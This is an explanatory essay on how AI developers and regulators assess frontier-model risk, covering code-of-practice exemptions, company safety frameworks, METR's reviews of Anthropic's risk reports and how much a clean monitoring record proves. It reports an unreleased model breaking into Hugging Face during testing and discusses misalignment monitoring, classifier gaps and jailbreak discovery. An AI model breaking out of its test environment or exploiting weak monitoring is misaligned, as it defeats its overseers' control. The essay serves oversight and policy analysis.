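The code also requires a safety margin when a developer decides whether a risk is acceptable. The margin has to allow for weak elicitation, improvements after the assessment and safeguards that people get around. These provisions guard mainly against underestimating a model's risk. The code guards against overestimating it less directly, by listing human uplift studies among the methods a developer can use.

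After release, signatories must monitor how the model behaves in use. The code suggests collecting users' feedback, paying people who report faults, and watching public forums, software repositories and known malicious programs. The developer of an open-weight model can do all of this, but can't log how people use copies on their own computers. Signatories must also give enough outside evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards.

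The code uses comparisons with existing models in several places. Developers gather information about a risk by methods such as studying what other available models can do. They can also skip protecting a model against theft if it is less capable than at least one model whose parameters anyone can download. The reasoning is that the marginal risk is small, because a thief would gain little from the weaker model. But open-weight models lag closed ones by different amounts in different subjects, so a closed model could be weaker overall and still be stronger in biology. The exemption is safe only if the open-weight model is at least as good in every field where the closed one could do serious harm.

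Another exemption comes close to treating benchmark parity as proof of safety. Developers normally have to arrange an independent evaluation. According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, they can avoid this by showing that their model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, a judgment that rests partly on comparable benchmark performance. This exemption is reasonable for two versions of a closed model behind the same safeguards. Exempting an open-weight model because it matches a closed one on benchmarks would be a mistake, since benchmarks don't measure the monitoring that protected the public from the closed model.

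### What the leading companies do

*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August OpenAI began rewriting its Preparedness Framework, which sets out when a model is too dangerous to release. OpenAI also introduced monitoring that checks every token a model produces and aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. The monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to computing costs, and OpenAI now requires it for reinforcement learning on its more capable models.

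The unreleased model that broke into Hugging Face during a test had no such monitoring, because OpenAI had underestimated the model's abilities. The company had also reduced the model's safeguards so that testers could measure its full cyber skills. A developer can therefore underestimate a model in its own laboratory, before the model has any users. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* now sets out separate protections for research, internal use and public release.

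Google uses critical capability levels, which mark the point where a model could do severe harm without further safeguards. *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026) describes a September update that added tracked levels below the critical ones for misalignment and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An earlier trigger makes an underestimate less harmful, because a model that scores slightly too low can still set off some precautions. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers elicitation, models of how attackers might work, outside testing, monitoring after launch and action against users' accounts.

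Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) explains that its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find jailbreaks, may not reflect the resources of the company's most capable opponents, such as state-sponsored teams. Anthropic therefore set out to build an internal method that finds jailbreaks at least as well as hundreds of bounty participants combined. It reports reaching this goal in October with an automated system tested against its biological weapons safeguards.

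Much of this depends on the developer controlling access, so testing before release matters far more for models with open weights. Z.ai published no safety framework for GLM-5.2, and The Next Web reports that the White House's voluntary scheme for reviewing cyber risk covers certain closed models but apparently not open ones. Open-weight models may therefore be the least likely to get a thorough assessment before release, even though they need it most.

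### How METR judged evidence from deployment

A developer can also argue that a model is safe because people have used it, or models like it, without disaster. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) uses such evidence in its case that there is little chance of severe harm from misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. One claim relies on experience with earlier Anthropic models, and another on monitoring and other measures to limit the harm if a model misbehaves.

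The strength of a clean record depends on how much the monitoring would have caught. Suppose an assessor starts with a 10 percent probability that a model sometimes misbehaves seriously. If monitoring would detect this 90 percent of the time and has found nothing, the probability falls to

(0.1 × 0.1) / (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9) ≈ 1.1 percent

If monitoring would detect it only 30 percent of the time, the same clean record lowers the probability to just 7.2 percent.

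In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave their best guess that Anthropic was right to call the risk low as of July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to the safeguards and alignment training, and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing examples in the private version of the risk report, they also thought the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

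Their review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. The doubt about monitoring is still credible. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary, points to Anthropic's disclosure of an eleven-month gap in the classifiers that screen a model's inputs and outputs for chemical and biological misuse. During that gap, a clean record from the classifiers would have been less reassuring than it looked.

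Whether a closed model's safety assessment applies to an open-weight model with the same benchmark scores depends on why the closed model is safe. If its risk is low because its capabilities are limited, the open-weight model should be about as safe, unless someone improves it. But if monitoring keeps the risk low, the assessment doesn't apply to copies of the open-weight model that nobody monitors.

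METR has also reviewed Anthropic's case that its models don't pose a catastrophic risk by automating research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covers the February report, drew partly on impressions of the models in public use and concluded that the report didn't adequately support a finding of very low risk. For the August report, METR received extensive private data. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk was low in July but says the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. By then, according to the blogger's commentary, Anthropic's best task-based tests had become too easy to measure further progress. When that happens, records of what models do in real work become more important, and outsiders can check them only if the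 developer shares them.

### Which evidence to use for each question

Assessors can't avoid all errors, but when the evidence is weak, they can choose whether to err toward overestimating or underestimating the risk. That choice should depend mainly on whether anyone could correct the mistake after release.

| Question | Evidence to use | Worse error |
|---|---|---|
| Could a determined, skilled group do harm? | The best results that experts get with a strong harness, fine-tuning and many attempts | Estimating too low, because one success may be enough |
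| How many less skilled people could? | Uplift trials with ordinary users, and estimates of how many would try | Estimating too high for a closed model, if its developer can tighten safeguards later; too low for an open-weight model |
| How long until a capability is available without safeguards? | The lag on tests of that capability, counted to the release of the weights | Estimating too long, because defenders will start too late |
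| What marginal risk does a release add? | Comparison with the models people can already use, including their safeguards | Estimating too low if no equal model is available without safeguards; too high if one already is |
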